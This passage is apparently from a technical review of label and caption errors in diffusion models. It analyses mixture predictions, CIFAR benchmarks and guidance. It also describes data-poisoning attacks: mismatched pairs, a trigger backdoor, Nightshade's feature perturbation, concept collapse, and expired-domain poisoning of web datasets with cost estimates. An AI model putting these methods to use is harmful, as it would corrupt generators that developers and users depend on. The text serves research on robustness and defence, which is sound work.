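| 5 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

At noise 5, the picture's position gives almost no information about its class, so both weights are close to the 0.20 that the label alone implies. At noise 0.5, the weights depend almost entirely on the position. A noisy picture near +1 moves toward a cat, as it would in a model trained on clean labels. But a noisy picture near −1 moves toward a dog, although the user asked for a cat. A model trained on clean labels would move it toward +1 at every noise level, because every training picture with that label was at +1.

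If the generator adds fresh randomness at each step, the weight $\omega_{\text{dog}}$ also equals the chance that the current picture ends up as a dog. Na and colleagues instead used a deterministic sampler, where the starting noise determines the result. In this example, the lowest fifth of starting values (those more than about 0.84 standard deviations below average) end at −1 and the rest end at +1.

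Wrong labels therefore have most of their effect in the early, very noisy steps, where they let some pictures drift toward the wrong class. The later steps then finish whichever animal has begun to appear. The noise level that separates these two stages depends on how far apart the classes are. Na and colleagues give a similar example with classes centred on (3, 3) and (−3, −3). At the centre of the right class, the wrong class's weight stays below 1% until the noise reaches about 3. In the one-number example, it passes 1% at about 0.8.

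Measurements on photographs fit this account. Na and colleagues estimated the weights while training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and found that on average only 1.3 classes had a weight above 0.01. If the noise added to the pictures had hidden their class completely, 40% symmetric flips on CIFAR-10 would have given the correct class a weight of 0.6 and each of the nine others 0.044, so all ten would have been above 0.01. Most noisy pictures in training must therefore still have shown their class fairly clearly. The estimates come from a classifier that can become overconfident at low noise, so the true average may be somewhat higher.

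In *DELTA*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured how well a diffusion model could identify a picture's class from its denoising errors at one noise level at a time. At low noise, the errors revealed little about the class because the network could restore the picture whichever label it received. The errors were unreliable at the highest noise levels and informative only in an intermediate band.

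All of this evidence is indirect. A direct test would run the early steps of generation with a model trained on clean labels and the later steps with one trained on flipped labels, then count the mismatches.

### Damage on CIFAR-10

The final mixture doesn't depend on when the wrong class gets in, so it still predicts how often an untreated model (one trained on flipped labels without any correction) should draw the wrong class. The table compares this prediction with Na and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10 and is sorted by predicted mismatch.

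| Flips | Share of all labels flipped | Predicted mismatch | FID | Class-wise FID | CAS, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 1.92 | 10.23 | 77.74 |
| 20% asymmetric | 10% | 9% | 2.02 | 11.97 | 72.66 |
| 40% asymmetric | 20% | 17% | 2.23 | 15.18 | 68.98 |
| 20% symmetric | 20% | 20% | 2.00 | 16.21 | 66.80 |
| 40% symmetric | 40% | 40% | 2.07 | 30.45 | 47.21 |
| 60% symmetric | 60% | 60% | 2.17 | 48.94 | 29.72 |
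| 80% symmetric | 80% | 80% | 2.22 | 72.51 | 9.93 |

Class-wise FID and CAS rank all seven models in the predicted order. The mixture of classes under each label also explains why 40% asymmetric flips do slightly less damage than 20% symmetric ones, which change the same number of labels. When 2,000 trucks are labeled "automobile" alongside 5,000 real automobiles, they make up only 29% of the images with that label, and the "truck" label still contains only trucks. FID, by contrast, is no better for the model predicted to draw the wrong class 17% of the time than for the one predicted to do so 80% of the time.

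Class-wise FID rises faster than the flip rate. The increase over the clean model grows roughly as the 1.7th power of the symmetric rate, so going from 60% to 80% raises FID about four times as much as going from 0% to 20%. At 80%, CAS is no better than guessing among ten classes, even though the correct class should still supply 20% of each label's pictures and every other class only 9%. The GANs in the previous section had almost stopped responding to the label at this flip rate. The same may have happened here, but Na and colleagues don't count how many pictures show the requested class.

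The researchers attribute part of the damage to poorer pictures, which the theorem does not predict. A model that had learned the weighted score exactly would draw good cats and good dogs in the wrong proportions. Two further measures, density (picture quality) and coverage (variety), suggest that these wrong proportions account for most of the damage. Both can be computed over all pictures or class by class. At 40% symmetric flips, density falls only from 103.1 to 100.9 over all pictures, but from 102.6 to 73.0 class by class. Coverage falls from 81.9 to 80.9 over all pictures and from 81.6 to 71.6 class by class.

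### CIFAR-100 and other tests

CIFAR-100 has only 500 training pictures per class, compared with 5,000 for CIFAR-10, and its results are worse from the start.

| Flips | FID | Class-wise FID | CAS, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.51 | 66.97 | 39.50 |
| 20% asymmetric | 2.76 | 75.39 | 33.31 |
| 40% asymmetric | 2.73 | 89.13 | 23.50 |
| 20% symmetric | 2.96 | 79.91 | 25.49 |
| 40% symmetric | 3.36 | 100.04 | 15.41 |

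With 40% symmetric flips, the model keeps 39% of its clean CAS, while the CIFAR-10 model keeps 61%. One likely reason is that the flips leave only about 300 correctly labelled pictures per class. The class-wise FIDs are less reliable because they rely on only 500 pictures per class, and even the clean model scores 67.

The asymmetric pattern also differs on CIFAR-100, where labels flip in a cycle within each group of similar classes. Some pictures from each class get the label of the next class, and some from the last class get the label of the first. Every label therefore loses as many pictures as it gains, so the generated pictures keep the right class proportions. FID stays flat between 20% and 40% asymmetric flips, whereas it rose on CIFAR-10. This supports the earlier explanation that one-way flips raised FID on CIFAR-10 by putting too many trucks, birds and deer among the generated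 pictures.

At equal rates on CIFAR-100, symmetric and asymmetric flips should produce equal numbers of pictures of the wrong class, yet symmetric flips do more damage. The difference in class-wise FID probably arises because asymmetric flips bring in similar classes. For example, aquarium fish among the flatfish change the features less than pictures from 99 unrelated classes do. The CAS result is harder to explain, because a 60-to-40 split between two classes should harm an ideal classifier more than one correct class against 99 rare wrong ones, but the real classifiers were more accurate with the split.

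Flipped labels also damage diffusion models built on a second framework. With 40% symmetric flips on CIFAR-10, one such model had a class-wise FID of 29.31 and a CAS of 52.7%. A GAN that Na and colleagues trained on the same labels did worse on both measures, with a class-wise FID of 53.26 and a CAS of 33.3%. The diffusion model's pooled FID was also far better (2.07 against 14.93), so its mistakes are more lifelike than the GAN's, and better image quality does not prevent the damage.

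On Clothing-1M, where the label errors are real, the untreated diffusion model reached an FID of 6.67 and a CAS of 46.5%. The projection GAN in the previous section had a worse FID (9.4) but a slightly higher CAS (48.6%). The two studies may have used different classifiers to compute CAS, so the two-point gap means little. Still, these scores give no sign that switching to diffusion reduced the confusion between garments.

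### Two later studies of untreated models

*Robust Learning of Diffusion Models with Extremely Noisy Conditions* reports untreated models at higher flip rates. Its CIFAR-10 results can be compared with those of Na and colleagues:

| Symmetric flips | FID, later study | FID, Na and colleagues | Class-wise FID, later study | Class-wise FID, Na and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3.67 | 2.17 | 51.69 | 48.94 |
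| 80% | 5.84 | 2.22 | 79.42 | 72.51 |

The two studies' results are roughly consistent for class-wise FID but not for FID, which more than doubles between 40% and 80% flips in the later study. That study's results for 0%, 20% and 40% flips are identical to those of Na and colleagues, so it has no clean baseline of its own for this comparison. The increase therefore reflects both the extra flips and any difference in training or measurement between the two research groups.

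Its CIFAR-100 results make such a difference look likely. Class-wise coverage for the untreated model rises from 60.6 at 40% flips to 74.4 at 60%, though extra wrong labels should not improve it. FID more than doubles over the same interval, from 3.36 to 7.07. Na and colleagues trained the clean model and the 80% model themselves, so their figures are better evidence of how FID responds.

Wu and colleagues trained on 40% flips and report a class-wise FID on CIFAR-10 of 29.84 for symmetric flips and 14.70 for asymmetric ones, close to the earlier results. On ImageNette, a ten-class selection from ImageNet, 40% symmetric flips raised class-wise FID from 40.2 to 80.3 and FID from 11.5 to 14.1. Their uncorrected model is also trained to classify pictures, so it isn't a plain diffusion model. They see three faults in samples from models trained on imperfect labels. Some pictures show the wrong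 class, which follows from the theorem. The other two faults, poor quality and pictures that look too alike within a class, don't follow from it.

### How guidance changes the mixture

The models so far use the learned score as it is. In practice, people often strengthen the effect of the label with classifier-free guidance. During training, the label is left out of a random share of examples, so the same network also learns an unconditional score. During generation, the difference between the two scores is multiplied by a factor $g$:

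$$s_{\text{guided}}=s(x)+g\,\big(s(x,t)-s(x)\big)$$

With $g=1$ there is no guidance. A larger $g$ pushes the picture further toward whatever distinguishes this label from the rest.

At each noise level, the guided score is the gradient of $\log\big[p_\sigma(x)\,P_\sigma(\text{label } t\mid x)^g\big]$. For a picture that clearly belongs to class $i$, the probability of label $t$ is the transition matrix entry $T_{it}$. If $\Pi_i$ is the share of class $i$ in the dataset, class $i$ should therefore appear in guided pictures in proportion to

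$$\Pi_i\,T_{it}^{\,g}$$

With $g=1$ this is the usual mixture. The table shows what it predicts for stronger guidance.

| Training data | Wrong pictures for "cat", g = 1 | g = 2 | g = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 cats, 1,000 dogs, 20% of dogs labelled "cat" | 17% | 3.8% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 cats, 10,000 dogs, 20% of dogs labelled "cat" | 67% | 29% | 1.6% |
| Ten equal classes, 40% symmetric flips | 40% | 4.7% | 0.03% |
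| Equal numbers of cats and dogs, 70% of labels swapped | 70% | 84% | 97% |

Guidance thus makes a generator behave more like a classifier. It favours the class whose pictures most often carry the requested label, so it removes wrong pictures when flips are in the minority and adds them when flips are in the majority. It also makes the flip rate within the source class matter more than the mixture weight β, which is why the second case improves so much. Guidance should be less effective against concentrated flips than scattered ones. If an attacker relabels 60% of black poodles as cats, doubling $g$ from 1 to 2 multiplies the odds of generating a black poodle rather than a cat by 0.6, compared with 0.2 for dogs relabelled at 20%.

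These predictions are approximate because the guided scores at different noise levels don't all belong to noisy versions of one distribution. The error seems small in the two-point example. With equal classes and 20% of each class's labels flipped to the other, the formula predicts that $g=2$ will reduce wrong pictures from 20% to 6%, and following the deterministic steps numerically gives nearly the same result. A trained network may do worse because it learns the scores imperfectly.

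Guidance must also act early to help. Once a picture is clearly a dog, the chance that it carries the label "cat" is 0.2 whatever the dog looks like, so small changes to the picture don't raise that chance and guidance can't steer it toward a cat. With clean labels, the chance would be close to zero but would rise as the picture became more cat-like. The same applies when a separate classifier trained on the flipped labels guides the model.

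Na and colleagues tested both kinds of guidance on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric flips, varying the strength and comparing FID with class-wise FID. At equal FID, the untreated model matched the requested class less well than one trained with a correction for the flips. So guidance doesn't fully make up for flipped labels, at least not without worsening FID. They didn't count wrong pictures, which would be needed to test the formula above.

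### Can a few wrong labels help?

*Slight Corruption in Pre-training Data Makes Better Diffusion Models* (Chen et al., 2024) reports that a small amount of label corruption during pre-training, the large first round of training, can improve a diffusion model. The experiments above used far more flips, so their results don't necessarily contradict this finding. The lowest rate Na and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 changed 10% of all labels. At that rate, FID worsened from 1.92 to 2.02, and the Inception Score rose from 10.03 to 10.06, too little to count as an improvement.

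Under the theorem's assumptions of unlimited data and perfect training, a model trained on clean labels reproduces each class exactly, so wrong labels can only make it less accurate. Any benefit from them must therefore come from the limits of real training. For example, a model that sees few pictures under each label may memorise them, and some wrong labels might make that harder.

Slight corruption may do almost no harm when people use guidance. If 1% of the dogs in the first row of the table carry the label "cat", the formula predicts that dogs will make up about 1% of the images generated for "cat" without guidance and only 0.01% with $g=2$. A small gain in variety or quality could easily outweigh that harm. This is one way to reconcile the two sets of results, and experiments that vary both the flip rate and $g$ could test it.

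Even if slight corruption does help, that would be weak evidence about the effects of attacks, because an attacker can concentrate the same number of flips in a few classes.

### Diffusion models as classifiers

One can also use a diffusion model to classify an existing picture. The method adds noise to the picture, has the network restore it under each candidate label, and compares the errors. Summed over noise levels with suitable weights, the errors approximate the log-probability of the picture under each label:

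$$\log p(x\mid t)\approx -\sum_\sigma c_\sigma\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert D(x_\sigma,t,\sigma)-x\rVert^2+\text{constant}$$

Here $x_\sigma$ is the picture with noise of strength $\sigma$ added, and $c_\sigma$ is the weight for that noise level. Bayes' rule then turns these values into a probability for each label.

For a model trained on flipped labels, these are the probabilities of the dataset's labels rather than the true classes. An ordinary classifier learns the same probabilities, so the same thresholds apply: 50% of the source class for asymmetric flips and 90% for symmetric flips with ten classes.

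However, flipped labels leave this method little margin for error. With clean labels, a picture of a dog can be far more probable under "dog" than under "cat". With 40% symmetric flips, every label's mixture contains some dogs, and no picture can be more than 13.5 times (0.6/0.044) as probable under one label as under another. That is a gap of at most 2.6 on the formula's logarithmic scale. The method must detect this gap by comparing sums of errors over thousands of pixel values, so modest inaccuracies in the network's output could change the answer.

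The gap also arises only at higher noise levels. At low noise, a network that has learned the flipped labels restores a dog equally well under "dog" and "cat", because the training data had dogs under both labels.

Wu and colleagues trained diffusion models on data with 40% of the labels flipped, then measured how accurately the models classified test pictures. For comparison, they trained an ordinary convolutional classifier of about the same size (56 million weights) on the same flipped labels.

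| Dataset and flips | Uncorrected diffusion model, % | Ordinary classifier, % |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40% symmetric | 80.2 | 67.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% asymmetric | 86.3 | 77.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 40% symmetric | 90.1 | 76.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 40% asymmetric | 85.4 | 82.0 |

The diffusion model beats the ordinary classifier in all four tests, but it had an advantage. It was still trained with the extra classification objective, which includes a term designed to stop it from memorising wrong labels, while the ordinary classifier had no such protection. A diffusion model trained without that objective might do worse.

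In a second comparison, Wu and colleagues corrected for flipped labels only in the denoiser's training, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 88.6% for symmetric flips and 88.8% for asymmetric ones. Flipped labels in the denoising objective therefore lowered accuracy by at least 8.4 and 2.5 percentage points, respectively, although the thresholds predict no loss at a 40% flip rate.

Memorisation probably accounts for some of this. On CIFAR-10, the uncorrected model's test accuracy rose early in training and then fell, as happens when ordinary classifiers begin to memorise wrong labels.

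## Wrong captions in text-to-image training

A caption works like several labels, one for each thing it names, so in a text-to-image model the mixture weight β applies to each word separately. For the word "cat", β is the share of pictures with "cat" in their captions that show the attacker's source class instead of a cat. The number of pictures without "cat" in their captions doesn't affect this share.

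### Few captions mention any one thing

Shan and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, counted how often English words occur in the captions of LAION-Aesthetics, using a version with about 600 million image-caption pairs from the web. More than 92% of the 22,833 words each appear in under 0.04% of captions, or fewer than 240,000 pictures. Even words that people often use in prompts are rare in captions. "Night" appears in 0.22% of them, "dragon" in 0.049% and "alien" in 0.0087%. Related words also teach a model about a concept, but even when they are counted, most concepts have a very small share of the data.

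An attacker who wants to corrupt "alien" therefore competes with about 52,000 pictures instead of 600 million. Adding 1,000 wrong pictures would still give a β of only 2%. But developers also update existing models on much smaller datasets. In 100,000 pairs drawn from the same source, only about nine captions would contain "alien", so 1,000 wrong pictures would give a β of 99%.

### Mismatched pairs as an attack

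Before introducing their own attack, Shan and colleagues tested plain mismatched pairs, in which a caption that mentions one concept (the target) accompanies an ordinary picture of another (the source). They trained one model from scratch and updated three existing ones, Stable Diffusion V2, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and DeepFloyd, on 100,000 clean pairs plus the mismatched ones. They prompted each model with the target concept and classified the resulting pictures with CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a text. The attack success rate is the share of pictures that CLIP assigned to the source concept.

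| Model | Mismatched pairs for one concept | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 500 | 77% |
| Trained from scratch | 1,000 | 92% |
| Existing models, updated | 750 | about 85% |
| Existing models, updated | 1,000 | over 90% |

The 1,000 wrong pictures could have a large effect because the update contained few correct ones, even though the existing models had originally learned each concept from an average of 986,000 related pictures. A word that appears in 0.2% of captions would have about 200 correct pictures in the update, and a word at 0.04% would have about 40. The corresponding values of β are 83% and 96%, so a success rate above 90% is roughly what we would expect from the mixture if the update overwrites most of what the model knew about the word. The experiment is good evidence about updates on small datasets. If the same 1,000 pairs had been in the original training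 data, they would have made up about 0.1% of the pictures related to the concept, and this experiment gives no reason to think they would have had much effect.

The attack's success on the model trained from scratch is harder to explain. The training data contained an average of 2,260 related clean pictures per concept, so 500 mismatched ones gave a β of 18%, yet the attack succeeded 77% of the time. Some of the clean pictures had captions that used other words, so the true β for the word in the prompt may have been considerably higher. It is unclear whether this fully explains the result.

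### Mislabelled pictures that carry a trigger

In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave 10% of the pictures in ImageNette, a small ten-class dataset, the wrong caption "A photo of a garbage truck", then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the dataset. They also stamped a trigger pattern on each mislabelled picture, which makes this a backdoor-style attack and more than a label flip.

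The ten classes are about equal in size, so roughly half the pictures with that caption showed something else. Of 1,000 pictures the model generated for the caption, 54.5% did not show a garbage truck. The training mixture alone would give about 50%, but Pan and colleagues used guidance with a weight of 5. By the formula in the previous section, guidance that strong should have removed nearly all the wrong pictures, because only about one in nine pictures from each of the other nine classes had the wrong caption.

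The trigger probably prevented this, because every picture with the trigger had the garbage-truck caption. To the model, these pictures form a group with a flip rate of 100%, as closely tied to the caption as real garbage trucks are. The two groups are equally large, so the formula predicts an even split at any guidance strength. Guidance should suppress mislabelled pictures more easily when they have no trigger, so the 54.5% is a poor estimate of the effect of plain label flips.

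Another 19.4% of the pictures did show a garbage truck, but with the trigger on it, a combination absent from the training data. Guidance may cause this too, since it exaggerates whatever distinguishes one caption's pictures from the rest. Outputs for the other captions showed no sign of the attack, and their FID was 22.9 with or without it.

### Nightshade

Shan and colleagues released Nightshade, their clean-label attack, as a tool for artists who want to discourage companies from training on their work without permission.

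It exploits the way that latent diffusion models, the most common kind of text-to-image model, process their training pictures. A fixed network, the feature extractor $F$, first compresses each picture into a short numerical code, and the diffusion model learns to generate these codes instead of pixels. Nightshade starts with a picture of, say, a bird and looks for a small change $\delta$ to its pixels that brings its code close to that of a chandelier:

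$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert F(x_{\text{bird}}+\delta)-F(x_{\text{chandelier}})\rVert\qquad\text{with }\delta\text{ too small for people to notice}$$

A person who checks the example sees a bird with a caption about a bird, but the diffusion model trains on that caption paired with something close to the code for a chandelier. The example therefore affects training much like a mismatched pair.

About 100 Nightshade pictures were enough to corrupt one concept in SDXL, compared with 750 to 1,000 ordinary pictures with wrong captions. The difference probably comes from how Nightshade chooses captions and image features, rather than from disguising the mismatch. It selects captions in which the target word dominates and copies features from generated pictures of the source concept, which resemble each other more than photographs do. The poisoned examples therefore push the model's weights in similar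 directions, and their effects add up.

*Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2024) suggests that disguising the poisoned pictures weakens the attack, though it shares authors with the earlier study and so isn't an independent check on it. The researchers tested undisguised poison by giving generated pictures of the source concept captions that visibly didn't match. For disguised poison, they used the generated pictures as patterns for Nightshade's alterations. When they poisoned 100 concepts at once, the share of the poisoned model's pictures that matched their prompts fell from 90% to 65% with undisguised poison and to 73% with disguised poison.

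Nightshade's results date from 2023 and 2024, and later work has made its alterations easier to detect and remove. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes LightShed, a tool that Foerster and colleagues published the same year. LightShed is a network trained to reconstruct only the alteration to a picture, without the picture's content. If the reconstruction contains enough information (measured by its entropy), the tool flags the picture and subtracts the alteration from it. It works on Nightshade-like alterations and on those of Glaze, a related tool that protects artists' styles, even when someone has combined several alterations or moderately edited the picture afterwards. The alterations are apparently regular enough for a network to learn, so future protection tools may need less regular ones.

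None of this helps against plain mismatched pairs. A photograph of a dog captioned "cat" contains no alteration for LightShed to find.

### Spread to related words

Poisoning "dog" in a text-to-image model also corrupts "puppy", "husky" and "wolf", even if none of the poisoned captions contains those words. Shan and colleagues measured this spread in SDXL by grouping 2,000 concepts by the distance of their text embeddings (the lists of numbers the model converts words into) from that of the poisoned concept. The table gives the attack success rate for each group.

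| Distance from the poisoned concept | Average number of concepts | 100 poisoned pictures | 300 poisoned pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 6% |

The model's structure makes this kind of spread likely. Its text encoder, which produces the embeddings, stays fixed during training. Training mainly changes how the diffusion network uses the embeddings in its cross-attention layers, which determine which words influence which parts of the picture. These layers multiply every word's embedding by the same weight matrices, so no word has its own weights.

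A simplified calculation for one matrix $W$ shows the consequence. Suppose a training step changes the response to "dog", whose embedding is $e_{\text{dog}}$, in some direction $u$. The update to the matrix has the form $\Delta W=\eta\,u\,e_{\text{dog}}^{\top}$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and the response to any other word $w$ changes by

$$\Delta W\,e_w=\eta\,u\,\big(e_{\text{dog}}^{\top}e_w\big)$$

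The closer a word's embedding is to that of "dog", the more of the change it receives, so "puppy" gets almost all of it and "teapot" very little. A class-conditional model that learns a separate embedding for each class can more easily keep its classes apart.

This spread may help an attacker, because a user can't avoid the attack by choosing a synonym. It also makes the attack easier to notice, because it affects far more prompts than the attacker targeted.

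### Collapse when many concepts are poisoned

The small effects on unrelated words can accumulate. When Shan and colleagues poisoned hundreds of concepts in SDXL at once, its images got worse for all kinds of prompts.

| Concepts poisoned | CLIP alignment (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 15.0 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 28.5 |
| 250 | 0.24 | 39.6 |
| 500 | 0.21 | 47.4 |
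| Random noise instead of pictures | 0.20 | 49.4 |

Ding and colleagues found that when 500 concepts were poisoned, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored only slightly better than random noise, a failure they call model implosion. They fine-tuned the model on 50,000 image-caption pairs, including 40 poisoned pairs for each concept under attack. They then prompted it for 1,000 common objects, half of them from the pool of possible targets. They counted a generated picture as accurate if its CLIP score exceeded a threshold that 90% of the original model's pictures pass.

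| Concepts poisoned | Undisguised poison: accuracy on unpoisoned concepts, % | On poisoned concepts, % | Nightshade-style poison: accuracy on unpoisoned concepts, % | On poisoned concepts, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | – | 90 | – |
| 100 | 65.6 | 63.8 | 71.7 | 81.0 |
| 250 | 43.5 | 42.7 | 62.5 | 60.4 |
| 500 | 34.0 | 37.4 | 54.8 | 58.4 |

Poisoned concepts did about as well as unpoisoned ones, and sometimes better. This was because the model's handling of words in general had broken down. If the attack had only redirected each poisoned word to another object, those words should have scored far worse than the rest. Ding and colleagues looked at which parts of a picture the cross-attention layers linked to a word. The linked region had the shape of the object in the original model but looked like scattered noise in the collapsed one, even for "seashell" and "balloon", which were neither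 poisoned nor related to any poisoned concept.

Collapse is the best-documented way that wrong labels make a generator's output unpredictable. If a single class is flipped, someone who knows the flips can predict which wrong pictures will appear and how often. After a collapse, a request for a seashell may produce an incoherent picture even though no wrong caption in the training data mentions seashells.

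The mixture theory doesn't predict collapse, because it assumes that the model has learned its training data exactly. Collapse must therefore come from a failure to learn the data.

### Why models collapse

Ding and colleagues explain this failure with a measure they call alignment difficulty, or AD. For a training set of $N$ pictures $x_i$ with captions $y_i$, they compute

$$\mathrm{AD}=\frac{0.8}{N}\sum_i d(x_i,y_i)+\frac{0.2}{N^2}\sum_{i,k}\big|d_{\text{img}}(x_i,x_k)-d_{\text{txt}}(y_i,y_k)\big|$$

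where the distances $d$ come from CLIP. The first term is the average mismatch between a picture and its own caption. The second is large when similar pictures have dissimilar captions, or the reverse. Their idea is that a high AD means the model has more to learn than it has capacity for, so it falls back on blending the pictures associated with each word, and the blends depict nothing in particular.

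They prove a limited part of this. If concepts are either identical or completely distinct, and each poisoned concept gets the same number of poisoned pairs, there is a way to choose the pairs so that AD rises with the number of concepts. They conjecture that a high AD makes a model collapse, but can't say at what value it would happen.

In their experiments, AD rose as accuracy fell, but this is weaker support than it seems, because AD was little more than a count of wrong pairs. With 40 wrong pairs per concept, poisoning 100, 250 and 500 concepts corrupts 8%, 20% and 40% of the fine-tuning data. Ding and colleagues call this a very weak attack, which is fair for each concept but not for the whole dataset. With undisguised pairs, the first term of AD rose by 0.037, 0.094 and 0.189, each about 0.47 times the share of wrong pairs. The second term, which is meant to capture conflicts between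 concepts, fell slightly.

The number of concepts and the number of wrong pairs also rise together, so the results can't show which causes the collapse. Spreading 20,000 wrong pairs over 50 concepts in one run and over 500 in another could separate the two effects. AD also seems to miss some of the effect of Nightshade-style pairs. With 500 concepts poisoned this way, AD is 0.465 and overall accuracy is 56.6%. With 100 concepts poisoned by undisguised pairs, accuracy is higher, at 65.4%, even though AD is also slightly higher, at 0.470. One likely reason is that the alterations are designed to fool a different feature extractor from CLIP, which supplies the distances.

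*Awakening the Hydra* (2026) treats collapse as an obstacle for attackers, who may want to install backdoors for many concepts without otherwise disrupting the model. It attributes collapse to poisoned concepts whose cross-attention falls on overlapping parts of the picture. That is compatible with the calculation above, in which changes meant for one word leak into others through shared weights. Hundreds of small leaks in unrelated directions could add up to noise.

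### Where collapse does and doesn't occur

Every Stable Diffusion version that Ding and colleagues tried collapsed, but version 2.1 failed differently. After they poisoned 100 concepts, the share of its pictures that passed a test of visual appeal fell from 95% to 29%, and many were a single block of colour. They suspect that its decoder, which turns codes back into pixels, handles unfamiliar codes badly. Poisoning 500 concepts also reduced the accuracy of models that they trained from scratch on 150,000 pairs, from 76% to 52%. It made little difference whether the poisoned words were among the 500 most common or ranked between 1,500 and 2,000.

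Two further experiments are the closest to label flipping because they used real pictures with wrong labels. In the first, Ding and colleagues trained a model on ImageNet and then fine-tuned it on 50 pictures for each of 100 classes. In poisoned classes, all 50 pictures had the wrong label.

| Poisoned classes | Share of fine-tuning pairs that are wrong | Accuracy on poisoned classes, % | Accuracy on all other classes, % |
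|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | – | 73.5 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.3 | 72.4 |
| 50 | 50% | 0.2 | 56.7 |
| 100 | 100% | 0.0 | 19.0 |

With 10 classes poisoned, the model almost always draws something other than what the user asks for in those classes, but does nearly as well as before in the other 990. In the last row, accuracy on the other 900 classes falls by almost three quarters, even though none of them appear in the fine-tuning data. This is strong evidence that the damage spreads through weights the classes share, although the case is extreme because every image-caption pair in the fine-tuning set was wrong.

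The second experiment, on CIFAR-10, produced no collapse. Each poisoned class had 3,000 mislabelled pictures and 5,000 correct ones, for a β of 37.5%. When all ten classes were poisoned, 43% of generated pictures showed the right class, fewer than the roughly 60% expected from the mixture for this model. Ding and colleagues think that ten one-word prompts are simple enough for the model to learn even when many are wrong, which fits the earlier finding that flipped labels on CIFAR-10 barely affect picture quality. However, accuracy on unpoisoned classes was erratic, at 62% when two classes were poisoned and 87% when eight were.

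Repairing a collapsed model takes more data than causing the collapse. Training the model with 500 Nightshade-style poisoned concepts on 30,000 clean pairs raised its accuracy from 57% to 73%, well below the original 90%. Most of that gain came from the first 10,000 pairs. A developer with a saved copy from before the attack would do better to restore it.

### Ordinary caption errors

Captions contain many errors even without an attacker. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2024) measured how often captions name objects that aren't in the picture, in *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?*, a paper marked as work in progress. They compared the original web captions of 400,000 pictures with new ones from two captioners. They used the language model GPT-4o to list the objects each caption named and check them against the picture. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on each set of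 captions and tested whether it followed 800 prompts about colour, position, number and other features.

| Captions | Average length, words | Objects named | Share of those objects absent from the picture | Prompts followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 2.1 | 18.8% | 36.5% |
| LLaVA | 118 | 6.5 | 17.0% | 38.8% |
| Share-Captioner | 154 | 6.5 | 19.7% | 41.5% |

If GPT-4o's judgement is reliable, between a sixth and a fifth of the objects in each of the three caption sets are wrong. The longer captions contain about three times as many wrong objects as the originals, yet the models trained on them followed prompts better, apparently because the extra correct details outweighed the extra errors. Share-Captioner made more errors than LLaVA, but the model trained on its captions was better.

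Yu and colleagues conclude that even subtle errors have significant effects, but their experiments don't isolate errors, because the three caption sets differ in length, vocabulary and detail as well as accuracy. The researchers also show that two models trained on different captions for the same pictures diverge and then remain different. This shows that captions matter, but not that wrong words cause the harm. A direct test would use one set of captions and vary only how many objects they mention that aren't in the pictures.

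They also tried giving less weight to words that were doubtful according to the captioner's own probabilities. With both captioners, this raised the share of prompts that the image generator followed by 1.5 percentage points, a difference that chance could easily produce with 800 prompts. For the LLaVA captions, it also worsened FID from 27.3 to 31.5 and reduced accuracy on the number of objects from 21% to 12%.

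Ordinary caption errors, like scattered label flips, probably do little harm because most pictures for any given word still show the right thing. An attacker would concentrate the errors on one word. Captioners can accidentally produce a similar pattern because some of their mistakes are systematic. Yu and colleagues mention counts and spatial relations as typical weak points.

### Getting wrong pairs into scraped data

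An attacker still has to place wrong pairs in a dataset that a developer will use. Large web datasets such as LAION list web addresses with captions, and developers download the pictures themselves, sometimes years later. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) describes an attack that exploits this delay. The attacker buys an expired domain whose pictures are still on the list, then puts different pictures at the same addresses. The listed captions don't change, so developers download mismatched pairs. Carlini and colleagues estimated that \$60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures.

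But the attacker doesn't choose the captions. If they are typical, a word that appears in 0.04% of captions would appear in only 16 of those 40,000. Reaching 1,000 pairs for that word would cost about \$3,750 at the same price per picture, and probably more, since the attacker would buy the cheapest domains first. Choosing domains that already cover the subject, such as a defunct dog breeder's website, might lower the cost considerably.

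Carlini and colleagues' second attack targets datasets built from periodic snapshots of sites that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. The attacker makes a change just before a snapshot, so the snapshot keeps it even if an editor soon reverts it. This attack could also produce a true label flip if the attacker rewrote a caption without changing the picture. They proposed low-overhead defences against both attacks.

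The smallest poisoned share in the main collapse experiment was 8%, far more than the 0.01% of a dataset that an attacker can access cheaply. An attacker could much more realistically corrupt the images a model makes for one word during a small update than make a large model collapse during its original training. Many people poisoning their own pictures independently, as artists using Nightshade might, could together poison a larger share than a single attacker, but only if developers don't detect and clean the pictures first.

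Attackers can also target the smaller datasets that developers use later in training. For example, some developers fine-tune a generator on people's choices between pairs of pictures. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) poisons these comparisons with subtly altered pictures that look normal and match their prompts, and reports success rates of up to 96.88% on SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Like Nightshade, this is a clean-label attack, so it shows that the later stage is vulnerable but does not measure the effect of flipped preferences.

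Wrong captions on web pages may matter less than they once did. Yu and colleagues note that developers have commonly replaced scraped captions with longer ones from a captioning model since OpenAI did so for DALL-E 3. A captioning model that recognises the dog in a photograph will output "dog" even if the web page's caption was "cat". To corrupt the label, an attacker then has to make the captioning model output the wrong word.

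## Attacks that make automatic captioners write wrong labels

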